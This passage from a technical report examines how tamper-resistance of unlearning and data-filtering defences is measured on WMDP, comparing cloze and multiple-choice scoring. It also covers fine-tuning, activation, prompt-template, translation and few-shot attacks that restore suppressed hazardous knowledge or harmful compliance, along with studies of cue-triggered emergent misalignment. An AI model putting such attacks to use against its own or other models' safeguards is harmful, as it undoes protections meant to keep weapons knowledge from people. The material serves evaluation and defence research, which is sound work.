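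Fine-tuning can also bring back shortcuts that let a model answer from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) examined HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene, and GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of it. When prompted with only the options, models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But models fine-tuned on the options alone reached 93% accuracy on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. That training targeted the shortcuts directly, unlike an attacker's fine-tuning on scientific papers. Even so, the result means that checking a test for shortcuts with untampered models does not show whether tampered models could use them.

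### How cloze scoring hides the options

Under cloze scoring, the harness scores each option separately as a continuation of the question and picks the highest, so the model never gets to compare them. For an answer *a* made up of *n* tokens, the length-corrected score is

score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i* = 1…*n*</sub> log P(*a<sub>i</sub>* | prompt, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

The sum is the log probability of the whole answer, and dividing it by *n* gives the average per token. Without that division, longer answers tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

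The correction can change which answer scores highest, as a harmless example with invented probabilities shows. The question is "What makes the sky blue?", and for simplicity every token within an answer has the same probability.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Probability of the answer | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ocean | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | −4.61 | −2.30 |
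| Air scatters blue light most | 5 | 0.30 | 0.0024 | −6.02 | −1.20 |

By total log-probability, the short wrong answer wins. By the average per token, the correct answer wins.

The correction can also go too far and favor answers that contain fixed phrases, regardless of the question. In "Homo sapiens", the second word is almost certain once the first has appeared, so it raises the average even if the model gave "Homo" a low probability. Harnesses can also count length in characters instead of tokens, which can change which answer scores highest.

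Papers use the term "cloze" inconsistently. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) uses it for listing all the options in the prompt and comparing the probabilities of the four letters, which this report calls letter scoring. Comparing two cloze scores therefore requires checking whether each prompt included the options.

#### Scores in both formats before tampering

O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 WMDP biology questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "All of the above" as an option. They kept the other 1,076 for their cloze test. EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, lists the percentage scores in both formats on its *deep ignorance unfiltered* model page. The page also covers the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand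 disturbances to its internal activations.

| Model | Options visible (868 robust questions) | Options hidden (1,076 cloze questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49 | 29.09 |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.42 | 24.44 |

Scores on the robust questions differ from those in the earlier table by up to 0.7 points, which is well within chance variation.

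Showing the answer options changes which defence looks better. Circuit breaking scores below both filtered models when the options are visible. When they are hidden, both filtered models score at or near chance, while circuit breaking alone scores about three standard errors above chance. The filtered models still know ordinary biology, which may help them rule out wrong options even when they could not have produced the right answer.

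Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any flagged by their biology list. Their scores on the robust questions rose by 2.1 and 2.0 points respectively, so the gap between the models barely changed.

Hiding the options also makes recovery easier to measure for these models. It widens the gap between the unfiltered and strong-filter models from 7.6 points to 11.9. If an attack closed half the gap, the standard error of recovery would be about 0.27 with the options visible and 0.14 with them hidden, treating the three scores as independent. With an error of 0.27, a researcher could hardly tell that attack from a failed one.

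### What happened after tampering

#### Fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's developers had collected for unlearning research. The attack lasted up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones, and plotted the average.

EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* reports that all the models improved, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models were the most resistant in both formats, so hiding the answer options did not change the main finding about fine-tuning.

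EleutherAI counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the attacked model still scores below the unfiltered baseline. Filtering could meet that standard even if the attacked model regained most of the score that filtering removed. The result is also an average over four runs, so one run may have been more successful than the average suggests.

The attack could not have taught the models every answer on the test. *SHRED* (2026), an unlearning study, checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer appeared in the papers supplied with WMDP. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, but many of those matches were coincidences. If a score rises on questions that the papers do not cover, the model has probably regained suppressed knowledge, drawn on related knowledge or become better at guessing. Scoring covered and uncovered questions separately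 would help show how much of a recovery came from new learning.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles instead of hazardous papers, circuit breaking quickly failed, but the filtered models' scores did not change in either format. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not make the filtered models better at exploiting the answer options.

#### Attacks on internal activations

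The two formats gave different results when O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations instead of their weights. They added a disturbance at five layers and adjusted it until the model did well on 32 practice questions. Applying the same disturbance to the test questions raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but the corresponding attack did not work with cloze scoring. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the models may have learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

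That explanation is plausible. Thirty-two practice questions cannot contain the facts needed for hundreds of others, so whatever carried over must have been more general. If the attack had released hidden knowledge, the cloze scores should probably have risen too. But each format had its own attack, and the cloze version may have been harder to optimise. The attack may also have helped the models recognise answers that they could not produce. Showing the attacked model only the options would test the explanation directly. If its score rose as much without the questions as with them, the attack had taught it shortcuts.

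#### Training on false biology

A failed defence in the same study also suggests that scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then added the results to the filtered models' training data. They expected scores to fall, but they often rose. False biology should not teach correct facts, and they suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting the tests. But some true statements may have survived the rewriting, so the result does not clearly show that the models were guessing.

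#### Evidence from individual questions

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked for shortcuts in the questions that a model got right more often after fine-tuning. Their attack trained the model on facts other than those tested, so it did not directly teach the test answers. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions they examined. The correct option was the longest in 52% of those 21 questions and in 14% of the other seven.

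Those percentages correspond to 11 questions out of 21 and one out of seven. If length had no connection with the attack's success, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang only suspect that some questions are easy to guess, which is a fair reading of so few cases. The gap that Feng and colleagues found between letter and cloze scores after fine-tuning also supports that suspicion. Together, these results give some reason to think visible options can inflate recovery after fine-tuning, but no reliable estimate of how much.

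### Problems with cloze scoring

#### Low scores leave little room for measurement

Cloze questions are hard even for models that have the knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no filtering or unlearning, scored 64.6% on the robust multiple-choice questions and 46.3% on the cloze questions. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 36.3% on the cloze questions, only 11 points above guessing. It could therefore be hard to tell a defence that removed half of this model's knowledge from one that removed nearly all of it.

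Once accuracy has reached chance, it also stops reflecting further changes in the model. Sondej and Yang found that, during unlearning, the probability of the model generating the harmful answer kept falling after multiple-choice accuracy had levelled off. During an attack, the correct answers could likewise become steadily more probable without yet overtaking the wrong ones, so the attack would appear to be failing even though it was making progress.

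Reporting the average log-probability of the correct answers alongside accuracy would reveal such progress. Another continuous measure is loss on unseen text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used it to study models trained from the start to suppress medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, these models needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as models trained on filtered data to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Loss has no floor at 25%, but it covers everything in the text, including style and harmless facts, so a fall in loss does not prove that a model has learned the hazardous parts.

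#### The score depends on wording

A model may be able to give the right answer in its own words but assign a low probability to the wording of the correct option. In the sky example, it might give a high probability to "Shorter wavelengths scatter more" and a low one to "Air scatters blue light most". Cloze scoring counts only the exact text of the four options, so a wrong option can outscore the right one because its wording is more familiar.

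Li and colleagues note that many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data. Tampering with a model by fine-tuning it on such papers may make the answers more probable partly because their phrasing has become familiar. The model may also have learned the facts, but the rise in probability would overstate how much it learned.

Hiding the options from the model does not remove every clue in them, because the harness still compares the same four texts, and the correct one may be longer or more fluent than the others. Scoring the answers without the question is a simple way to check for such clues, as an options-only test does for multiple choice. The strong-filter model's score of 24.4% suggests that these clues did not help it before the attack, but the check is worth repeating on every attacked model.

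#### The questions are different

The cloze test leaves out 197 questions, more than 15% of the original. Many of these ask which option is best, worst or most likely, and weighing alternatives may matter more to someone planning an attack than recalling a name. A model could get better at those judgements without any change in its cloze score.

The two formats are also hard to compare because the tests use different sets of questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the shortcut questions from the multiple-choice test but not from the cloze test. Removing them left 868 robust questions, so at least 208 of the 1,076 cloze questions must be shortcut questions. The difference between a model's two scores therefore reflects the questions as well as the format. At least 671 questions are in both sets, and scoring models on those in both formats would isolate the effect of showing the options.

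#### Some knowledge appears only when the options are visible

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and unlearning can affect the two differently. Sondej and Yang tried a method that directly lowered the model's score for each word of a harmful answer. This largely stopped the model from recalling the answer, but it could still recognise the answer among four options. They consider recognition much less harmful than recall, but take the result as a warning that the method might fail in other ways.

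The same distinction may explain why some models with similar cloze scores score differently when the options are shown. Gemma-3 4B and the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* both scored about 36% on the cloze questions, but on the robust multiple-choice questions Gemma scored 52.4% and the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. Gemma may be better at exploiting the options, or it may have knowledge that cloze scoring doesn't detect.

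A multiple-choice score may overstate the danger from an attacker who starts with no information, because that attacker needs a model that can produce the answer. But an attacker who already has a short list of possible methods could use a model that only recognizes the right one, and a cloze score would miss that ability. If only the multiple-choice score rises after tampering, evaluators should run an options-only test on the attacked model before claiming that knowledge has returned.

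## Should the test prompt match the format of the attack data?

A worst-case test should include both the format of the attack data and other formats. Fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to the prompt format used in training, so a test in another format may miss it. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a general instruction dataset. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 45% of harmful requests in the format it had trained on, but to only 5% in a plainer chat format. In some of their other experiments, the highest harm score came from a format the model had not trained on.

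### How fine-tuning ties behaviour to a prompt

Most attacks on refusal training use pairs of a request *x* and a reply *y*. Before training, software places each request in a template *T*, which may add role markers, a system message (standing instructions at the start of the conversation), a persona or some fixed wording. Training then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce

loss = −Σ log P<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *T*(*x*))

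Every request in this sum is formatted with the template *T*. Training can lower the loss by making the model more compliant in general, or only when features of *T* are present, and the formula does not favour the general change. A test that uses a different template measures only the part of the change that carries over to that template.

The replies in the attack data matter as well as the prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless questions with answers written by people, and then on the same questions with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers raised harmful compliance far less. The damage seems to depend on how the replies differ in content or style from what the model would have written, since updating the weights is not enough to explain it.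 The experiment does not separate content from style.

### A grid of attack and test formats

Two attack formats and two test formats give four combinations:

| | Test in format A | Test in format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack data in format A** | Effect of the attack in its own format | How far the A attack carries over to B |
| **Attack data in format B** | How far the B attack carries over to A | Effect of the attack in its own format |

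The unattacked model also needs a score in each format, because some formats draw out more harmful answers whatever the training. For the same reason, comparing two cells in one row is not enough to show that matching matters. The test format might simply be a more permissive one. Comparing two cells in one column has a similar problem, since one attack might be stronger than the other. Using all four cells cancels both differences:

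match effect = ½ × [(*s*<sub>AA</sub> + *s*<sub>BB</sub>) − (*s*<sub>AB</sub> + *s*<sub>BA</sub>)]

The first letter stands for the attack format and the second for the test format. The result is the average score when the formats match minus the average when they differ.

### The maths experiment

Lyu and colleagues tested a larger set of template combinations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using several templates and three random seeds, then tested the models with every template. Their harm test, DirectHarm4, has 400 requests from four categories that tended to produce harmful answers after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage rated 5.

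Plain chat uses only the model's role markers. Alpaca chat adds the standard wording of Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. Safety chat adds a system message telling the model to be helpful but safe.

| Training format | Tested in plain chat | Tested in Alpaca chat | Tested in safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
| Plain chat | 11.00 | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Alpaca chat | 8.08 | 46.42 | 1.00 |
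| Safety chat | 6.83 | 18.92 | 18.08 |

In each column, the model trained in that format has the highest score. The match effect is the average score when the training and test formats match minus the average when they differ. For plain chat and safety chat, it is ½ × [(11.00 + 18.08) − (1.08 + 6.83)], or 10.6 points. For plain chat and Alpaca chat, it is 14.4 points.

Within the rows, however, the matched format did not always produce the highest score. The model trained in plain chat scored 20.5% in Alpaca chat, nearly twice its score in its own format. The Alpaca wording drew more harmful answers than plain chat from all four models, including the one with no fine-tuning. Testing the plain-chat model only in its matched format would have understated the harm it could produce by almost half.

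Results for other templates and models also show that matching doesn't guarantee the highest score. A Llama model trained on prompts that included an example of a refusal scored 19.2% when tested in plain chat, compared with 11.0% for the model trained in plain chat. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with the safety message, it scored 27.0% when tested with the message and 36.3% without it.

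Maths ability carried over between formats better than harmful compliance did. The plain-chat Llama model solved 33.4% of the maths problems in its own format and 30.0% in safety chat, but its harmful answers fell from 11.0% to 1.1%. Checking that a tampered model still works in the test format would not have revealed the drop in harmful answers.

A test can also match the training data in its subject. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 prompts that began like maths problems and ended with a harmful request. They trained a plain-chat model on the maths data mixed with examples of refusals. It gave harmful answers to 0.25% of DirectHarm4 requests but to 14% of the maths-like ones, up from 4% before fine-tuning. The test is narrow because all 100 prompts ended with the same harmful request, but it shows that the refusal examples had not covered prompts that resembled the maths data.

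Lyu and colleagues advise companies that host a fine-tuned model and control its template to leave the safety message out of training and add it when people use the model. This combination produced the 1.1% score. Anyone with the weights can delete the message, so the score is weak evidence of the risk from an open-weight release.

### Later evidence

#### Chat and plain text on newer models

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, repeated the comparison with newer models and a different kind of training, knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a set of answers and from the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each token. They distilled three small models on the same harmless data, formatted either with the chat template or as plain text, and measured how often each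 model complied with harmful requests. The match effects below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model and test set | Chat-trained, chat test | Chat-trained, plain test | Plain-trained, chat test | Plain-trained, plain test | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, SORRY-Bench | 30.9 | 54.4 | 27.4 | 50.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2, HarmBench | 39.8 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2, SORRY-Bench | 51.4 | 71.5 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 0.8 |
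| Gemma 2, HarmBench | 19.6 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, SORRY-Bench | 41.0 | 54.1 | 34.9 | 57.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, HarmBench | 30.8 | 38.6 | 17.8 | 38.4 | 6.4 |

The match effect is clear in three rows and close to zero in the other three, and even the largest effect is smaller than those for the maths-trained Llama. The test format had a more consistent effect: every model complied more often in plain text than in the chat template, whichever format it was trained in, and so did the original models. For these models, a plain-text test gives a better estimate of the worst case than one that matches the training format.

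Comparing each score with the original model's score in the same format shows how much an attack added. Qwen complied with 17.7% of HarmBench requests in the chat template before distillation and 17.8% after plain-text distillation, which suggests that the training did no harm, but in plain text its score rose from 33.9% to 38.4%. After plain-text distillation, Llama's HarmBench score rose by 17.6 points in the chat template and fell by 2.1 points in plain text, where it had already been high. Testing Llama only in plain text, to match the attack data, would have missed the increase in the chat template.

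Partly matching a template can distort the baseline even more. Removing only the role markers from Qwen's chat template raised the original model's HarmBench score from 17.7% to 48.8%. In that format, the chat-trained model scored 45.8%, so it looked slightly safer than the original.

Measurements of a model's internals also depend on the test format. Budathoki and colleagues used the chat template to estimate each model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Gemma's direction after plain-text distillation had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1 to the original, compared with 0.53 after chat distillation. But in plain text, the model distilled on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, about twice the original model's 19.9%. The 0.99 similarity therefore doesn't show that refusal survived in the format used for distillation.

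#### Behaviour that appears only with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report much larger gaps in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly.

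When 90% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned without a system message. Adding a system message with an instruction to answer as a Python string raised those rates to 25.0% and 43.3%. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same message before fine-tuning, so the message alone cannot explain the increase. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

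A cue can elicit the trained behavior even if it contradicts the training prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would have, under a system message telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The models almost never gave Hitler as their name without a system message, but nearly always did with the training message. A message telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the name at a substantial rate, though this rate varied widely between training runs.

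A test prompt that resembles the training data does not always reveal misalignment. After training on insecure code that users requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to a prompt with a similar educational framing 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

The topic of the fine-tuning data can act as a cue even when the answers in it are aligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on aligned answers about one topic increased misaligned answers mainly on related questions. Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on privacy, compared with 13% after training on safety.

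These studies measure bad conduct or compliance, not recovered knowledge of weapons, and most of the training was not an attack on a safeguard. They show that a tampered model can pass a standard test and fail a similar one, but they don't establish how often this happens with hazardous knowledge.

### RepNoise after harmless fine-tuning

*Representation Noising* introduced RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards noise, and tested it against harmless fine-tuning. Training on ten examples of an absolutely obedient persona raised the average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.02 to 4.2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.03 to 3.4 for the version with RepNoise. The paper counts this as a successful defence, but the defended model's rating still rose three-quarters as much as the undefended model's. Training on 52,002 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the defended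 model's rating more than the undefended model's, by 0.97 points compared with 0.66.

Qi and colleagues used two sets of 100 examples. One taught the obedient persona through harmless questions and answers that opened by agreeing to help. The other was a selection of harmless Alpaca examples from earlier research on innocent-looking data that weakens safety training. They trained the RepNoise model on each set for 25 passes, or at most 50 weight updates, then tested it by putting harmful questions into the template of the set it had trained on. The model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions over five runs on each of three benchmarks.

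This result does not isolate the effect of the template, because the persona-trained model was tested with the persona template and the Alpaca-trained model with the Alpaca template. Qi and colleagues' main tests of RepNoise after harmful fine-tuning used a third format, without a chat template. The templates may have contributed to the increase, since even the untrained model in the maths experiment gave more harmful answers with the Alpaca wording. Separating the effects of the data and the template would require testing both tampered models, and the RepNoise model before tampering, in all three formats.

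The uncertainty matters less for Qi and colleagues' conclusion that, as with TAR, the harmful information was probably never removed from the model. Neither training set contained any, so it must have come from the weights, whether the training or the template brought it out.

It is fair for the test prompt to match the format of the attack data, but not to reuse its questions. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions in the original RepNoise evaluation were also in the attack data, so a tampered model could have scored well by repeating answers it had learned in the attack. They repeated the harmful fine-tuning with separate questions for the attack and the test. The defended and undefended models still did not differ significantly, so memorised answers do not explain why the defence failed.

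### When the attack data has no prompt

Attacks on unlearning and data filtering often use training data that has no prompt template for the test to match. To attack TAR, Qi and colleagues trained the model on about 6,000 biology texts and computed the loss on every token, so the model learned to continue documents. They then tested it on WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions with lettered options. That test measures how well the attack carries over to a format absent from the attack data.

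The same attacks raised TAR's accuracy above 60%, so the mismatch did not prevent recovery. A high score in an unfamiliar format is good evidence that the model can use what it knows. A low score could mean either that the attack failed or that it restored knowledge the model can use when continuing a paper but not when answering a question.

One solution is to make the test more like the training data. A researcher could rewrite each question as the start of a textbook sentence and use cloze scoring on the possible endings. Measuring loss on unseen papers would match the training data even more closely.

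The other solution is to teach the model the test's format. After training the model on papers, an attacker could briefly fine-tune it on harmless questions and answers. The multiple-choice training in *Deep Ignorance* made little difference, but it came before any attack, and a model that has just been trained on thousands of papers may benefit more.

Training a model on the test format counts as part of the attack, because even harmless training can restore hazardous knowledge, as fine-tuning TAR on its retain set did. A fair comparison would give the same question-and-answer training to a defended model that had not seen the hazardous papers. If that model scored the same as the one trained on the papers, the test would have detected no effect from the papers.

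### Attackers and ordinary users

Matching the formats is most justified when the test is meant to measure what an attacker could do. The attacker chose the training template and can easily reuse it, so harmful answers in that format are a real result of the attack. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a defence. They include a safety message during safety training but remove it for testing, because users of open models may not keep it. An attacker has the same control over the prompt and can add text that makes the model more harmful.

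Attackers can try plain text, the standard chat template and the Alpaca wording, and keep whichever works best, whether or not it matches the attack data. The unattacked model needs to be tested in the same formats, or a template effect like TAR-Bio-v1's could be mistaken for recovery.

A matched score says much less about ordinary use. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model for harmless work will usually talk to it through the standard chat template, which is why Budathoki and colleagues used that template for their main results. If a share *q* of users' prompts resembles the attack data, the overall rate of bad answers is

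overall rate = *q* × matched rate + (1 − *q*) × unmatched rate

After training on 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate was 25.0% with the cue and at most 0.4% without it. If 1% of prompts contain the cue, the overall rate is about 0.6%. If half do, as might happen in a programming tool, it is about 12.7%. An evaluator who wants to describe ordinary use therefore needs both rates and an estimate of *q*, the share of prompts that contain the cue. That estimate is hard to make for an open-weight model because its developer cannot see how people use the copies.

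## Do few-shot examples and rewording bring out more knowledge?

Few-shot examples and rewording sometimes bring out more knowledge, but much of the reported gain comes from models starting to answer in the required format. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple changes to the prompt could raise an unlearned model's score more than tenfold. The starting scores were 1% and 3%, on tests where guessing gives 25%. The changes did bring out some suppressed knowledge, but far less than a tenfold rise suggests.

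Most of the evidence concerns unlearned models whose weights nobody had attacked. It is still relevant to tampering because recovery depends on the score before the attack.

### What solved examples can do

The solved questions in a few-shot prompt can raise a hazard score in three ways:

- They show the model how to answer, for instance with a single letter.
- They can move the model out of a suppressed state. A safeguard that reacts to hazardous-looking text may not react when other material surrounds the question.
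- They can supply facts that help with the test question.

Of these effects, only lifting suppression brings hazardous knowledge out of the weights. If examples lift suppression in a model that nobody has attacked, the defence had hidden the knowledge without removing it. If they lift it only after an attack, the attack helped recover the knowledge. Examples can also raise scores by showing the format, which corrects a measurement error, or by supplying facts, in which case the gain reflects what the researcher put in the prompt.

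The choice of examples helps to separate these effects. Five solved law questions can show the format and perhaps lift suppression, but they cannot teach virology. Held-out examples, which come from the same subject but not from the questions being scored, can also supply related facts or hints about how that test's correct answers tend to look. If held-out examples raise the score more than off-topic ones do, a researcher therefore needs to check whether the gain came from supplied information. The letter score can help to separate format from suppression. If examples raise the score for written answers but not the letter score, they have probably fixed only the format.

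In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar control to fine-tuning data. They trained unlearned models on general background about a topic and made sure the text did not directly answer any test question. They suggest the same material might work in a prompt, but did not test this.

Prompts can also carry information in less obvious ways. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on WMDP's biology questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string of tokens that helped the copy answer. Placing that string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the original had never trained on the test. They also calculate that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers needed to score 55%. That is an upper limit, and a string optimised on a handful of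 questions is unlikely to contain the answers to over a thousand others. But the experiment shows why examples written without reference to the test give clearer evidence of a model's knowledge than a prompt optimised to raise the test score.

### Tenfold gains from very low scores

Doshi and Stickland tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with RMU or LLMU. LLMU trains a model to give low probability to the text it should forget while keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. Some models had unlearned WMDP's hazardous texts. Others had unlearned Wikipedia biology articles, a harmless stand-in, and Doshi and Stickland tested those on ten biology-related MMLU subjects.

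Each five-shot prompt used examples from one of 17 other MMLU subjects, such as physics, marketing or law. The rewordings turned the question into a poem or a conversation, replaced its technical terms, added unrelated text before it, or translated it and its options into another language. For each model, Doshi and Stickland reported the highest score from roughly 40 prompts, which biases the result upwards.

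Both tenfold rises came from translation and occurred in the Llama model that had unlearned WMDP with LLMU. Its biology score rose from 3.0% to 37.4% in Hindi, and its cybersecurity score rose from 1.0% to 17.8% in Farsi. Five-shot prompting raised scores by a factor of 3.5 at most.

A score of 3% is possible on a four-option test because a reply with no usable answer counts as wrong. The Llama model answered only about 64 of the 1,273 biology questions in their original form, and got 38 right. In Hindi it answered about 980 and got 476 right, almost twice the 245 expected from guessing on those questions. The translation therefore brought out knowledge as well as getting the model to answer more often.

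Doshi and Stickland's way of choosing models made very low starting scores more likely. For all but one model, they tried different training settings until a version scored below 20% on the material it should forget and still performed acceptably elsewhere. A model that guessed on every question would score too high to qualify, so this rule favoured models that often gave no answer. The exception was Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, which they took from WMDP's developers.

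The table shows how much of each gain remains if every unanswered question earns the 25% credit expected from guessing. The figures are percentages for WMDP's biology questions, before and after the most effective prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Doshi and Stickland report for all questions and for answered questions.

| Model and method | Most effective prompt | Accuracy | Questions answered | Accuracy with guessing credit |
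|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | Hindi translation | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 26.7 → 43.2 |
| Llama, RMU | Five maths examples | 10.8 → 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 26.7 → 28.8 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | Bengali translation | 18.5 → 25.4 | 27 → 76 | 36.8 → 31.3 |
| Zephyr, RMU | Hindi translation | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 30.3 → 31.5 |

Only the Llama model with LLMU shows a clear gain after this correction. Five maths examples doubled the score of the Llama model with RMU, mainly by making it answer more often. Its accuracy on the biology questions it answered barely changed, from 29.6% to 30.4%. For Zephyr with LLMU, the corrected score fell with the prompt that had looked most effective, so that prompt may have made the model's knowledge harder to retrieve.

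Examples helped more on the harmless biology test. With five solved law questions in the prompt, the share of questions that the Llama model with RMU answered rose from about 40% to 89%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 34% to 42%. If the model had at first answered only the questions that unlearning had affected least, its accuracy should have fallen when it answered many more. The rise suggests that the examples undid some of the suppression of biology knowledge as well as fixing the answer format, since law questions could hardly have taught the model biology.

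### Rewording across eight unlearning methods

Jang and colleagues tried many of the same rewordings on a wider range of models, covering eight methods: RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, TAR, RepNoise, circuit breaking, and three other unlearning methods (ELM, GradDiff and PB&J). Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote most of the new versions of the questions. They scored both the model's most probable next token and its ranking of the four answer letters.

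For Zephyr with RMU, the rewordings changed the format of the answers much more than the knowledge in them. The share of replies that began with a valid letter ranged from 23% to 52%, and accuracy measured from the output ranged from 9% to 19%. The letter score stayed between 27% and 33%, compared with 30.2% for the original wording.

Doshi and Stickland doubled the same released model's accuracy to 29.3% by translating the questions into Hindi, but letter scoring already gives about the same accuracy on the untranslated questions. With Jang and colleagues' own Hindi translations, accuracy measured from the model's output was no more than 17.6%, so even the gain in format depended on the translation or the prompt setup.

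With ELM, by contrast, putting a meaningless passage of Hindi before the English question raised Zephyr's letter score from 30.2% to 57.1%. Its output accuracy was 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. Translating the questions themselves into Hindi left the letter score at 29.3%, so the language of the question cannot explain the effect.

This is the clearest case of a prompt lifting suppression. The Hindi passage contained no biology and showed no answer format, and the model already answered about 90% of the questions with a valid letter. Jang and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activations. With the Hindi passage in the prompt, the probes found knowledge in the ELM model that was hard to detect without it. The same passage raised the letter scores of four other ELM models by 18 to 25 points. Jang and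 colleagues do not know why the passage works, but suggest that the way Hindi text breaks into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

The next table covers eight defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all with letter scoring. The reworded score is the highest of ten for each model, and the general score comes from 100 MMLU questions.

| Method | WMDP biology, original wording | WMDP biology, best rewording | General knowledge |
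|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| Circuit breaking | 32.4 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

Apart from ELM, no method gained more than 4 points. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance when each is the best of ten attempts. Circuit breaking and PB&J left general knowledge largely intact, but the RepNoise model scored only 37.2% on the general test. It may have resisted rewording partly because it had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

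Jang and colleagues also tried five-shot prompts on RMU and ELM models, using WMDP biology questions that did not overlap with the test, but these did not help. Adding five hazardous questions to the prompt may trigger the suppression more strongly, because the prompt then looks more like the text that the unlearning targeted. If so, examples from the same subject could give a lower score than off-topic ones, even though they contain more relevant information. Testing that explanation would require trying both kinds of example on the same model.

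Automated searches can find better rewordings than a fixed list. *REBEL* (2026), which evolves its prompts over many rounds, reports a 93% success rate against one unlearning method on 100 of WMDP's biology questions. That rate comes from a search over many attempts, so it can't be compared with accuracy on a single prompt.

### Sixteen examples and an open book

#### Hazardous knowledge

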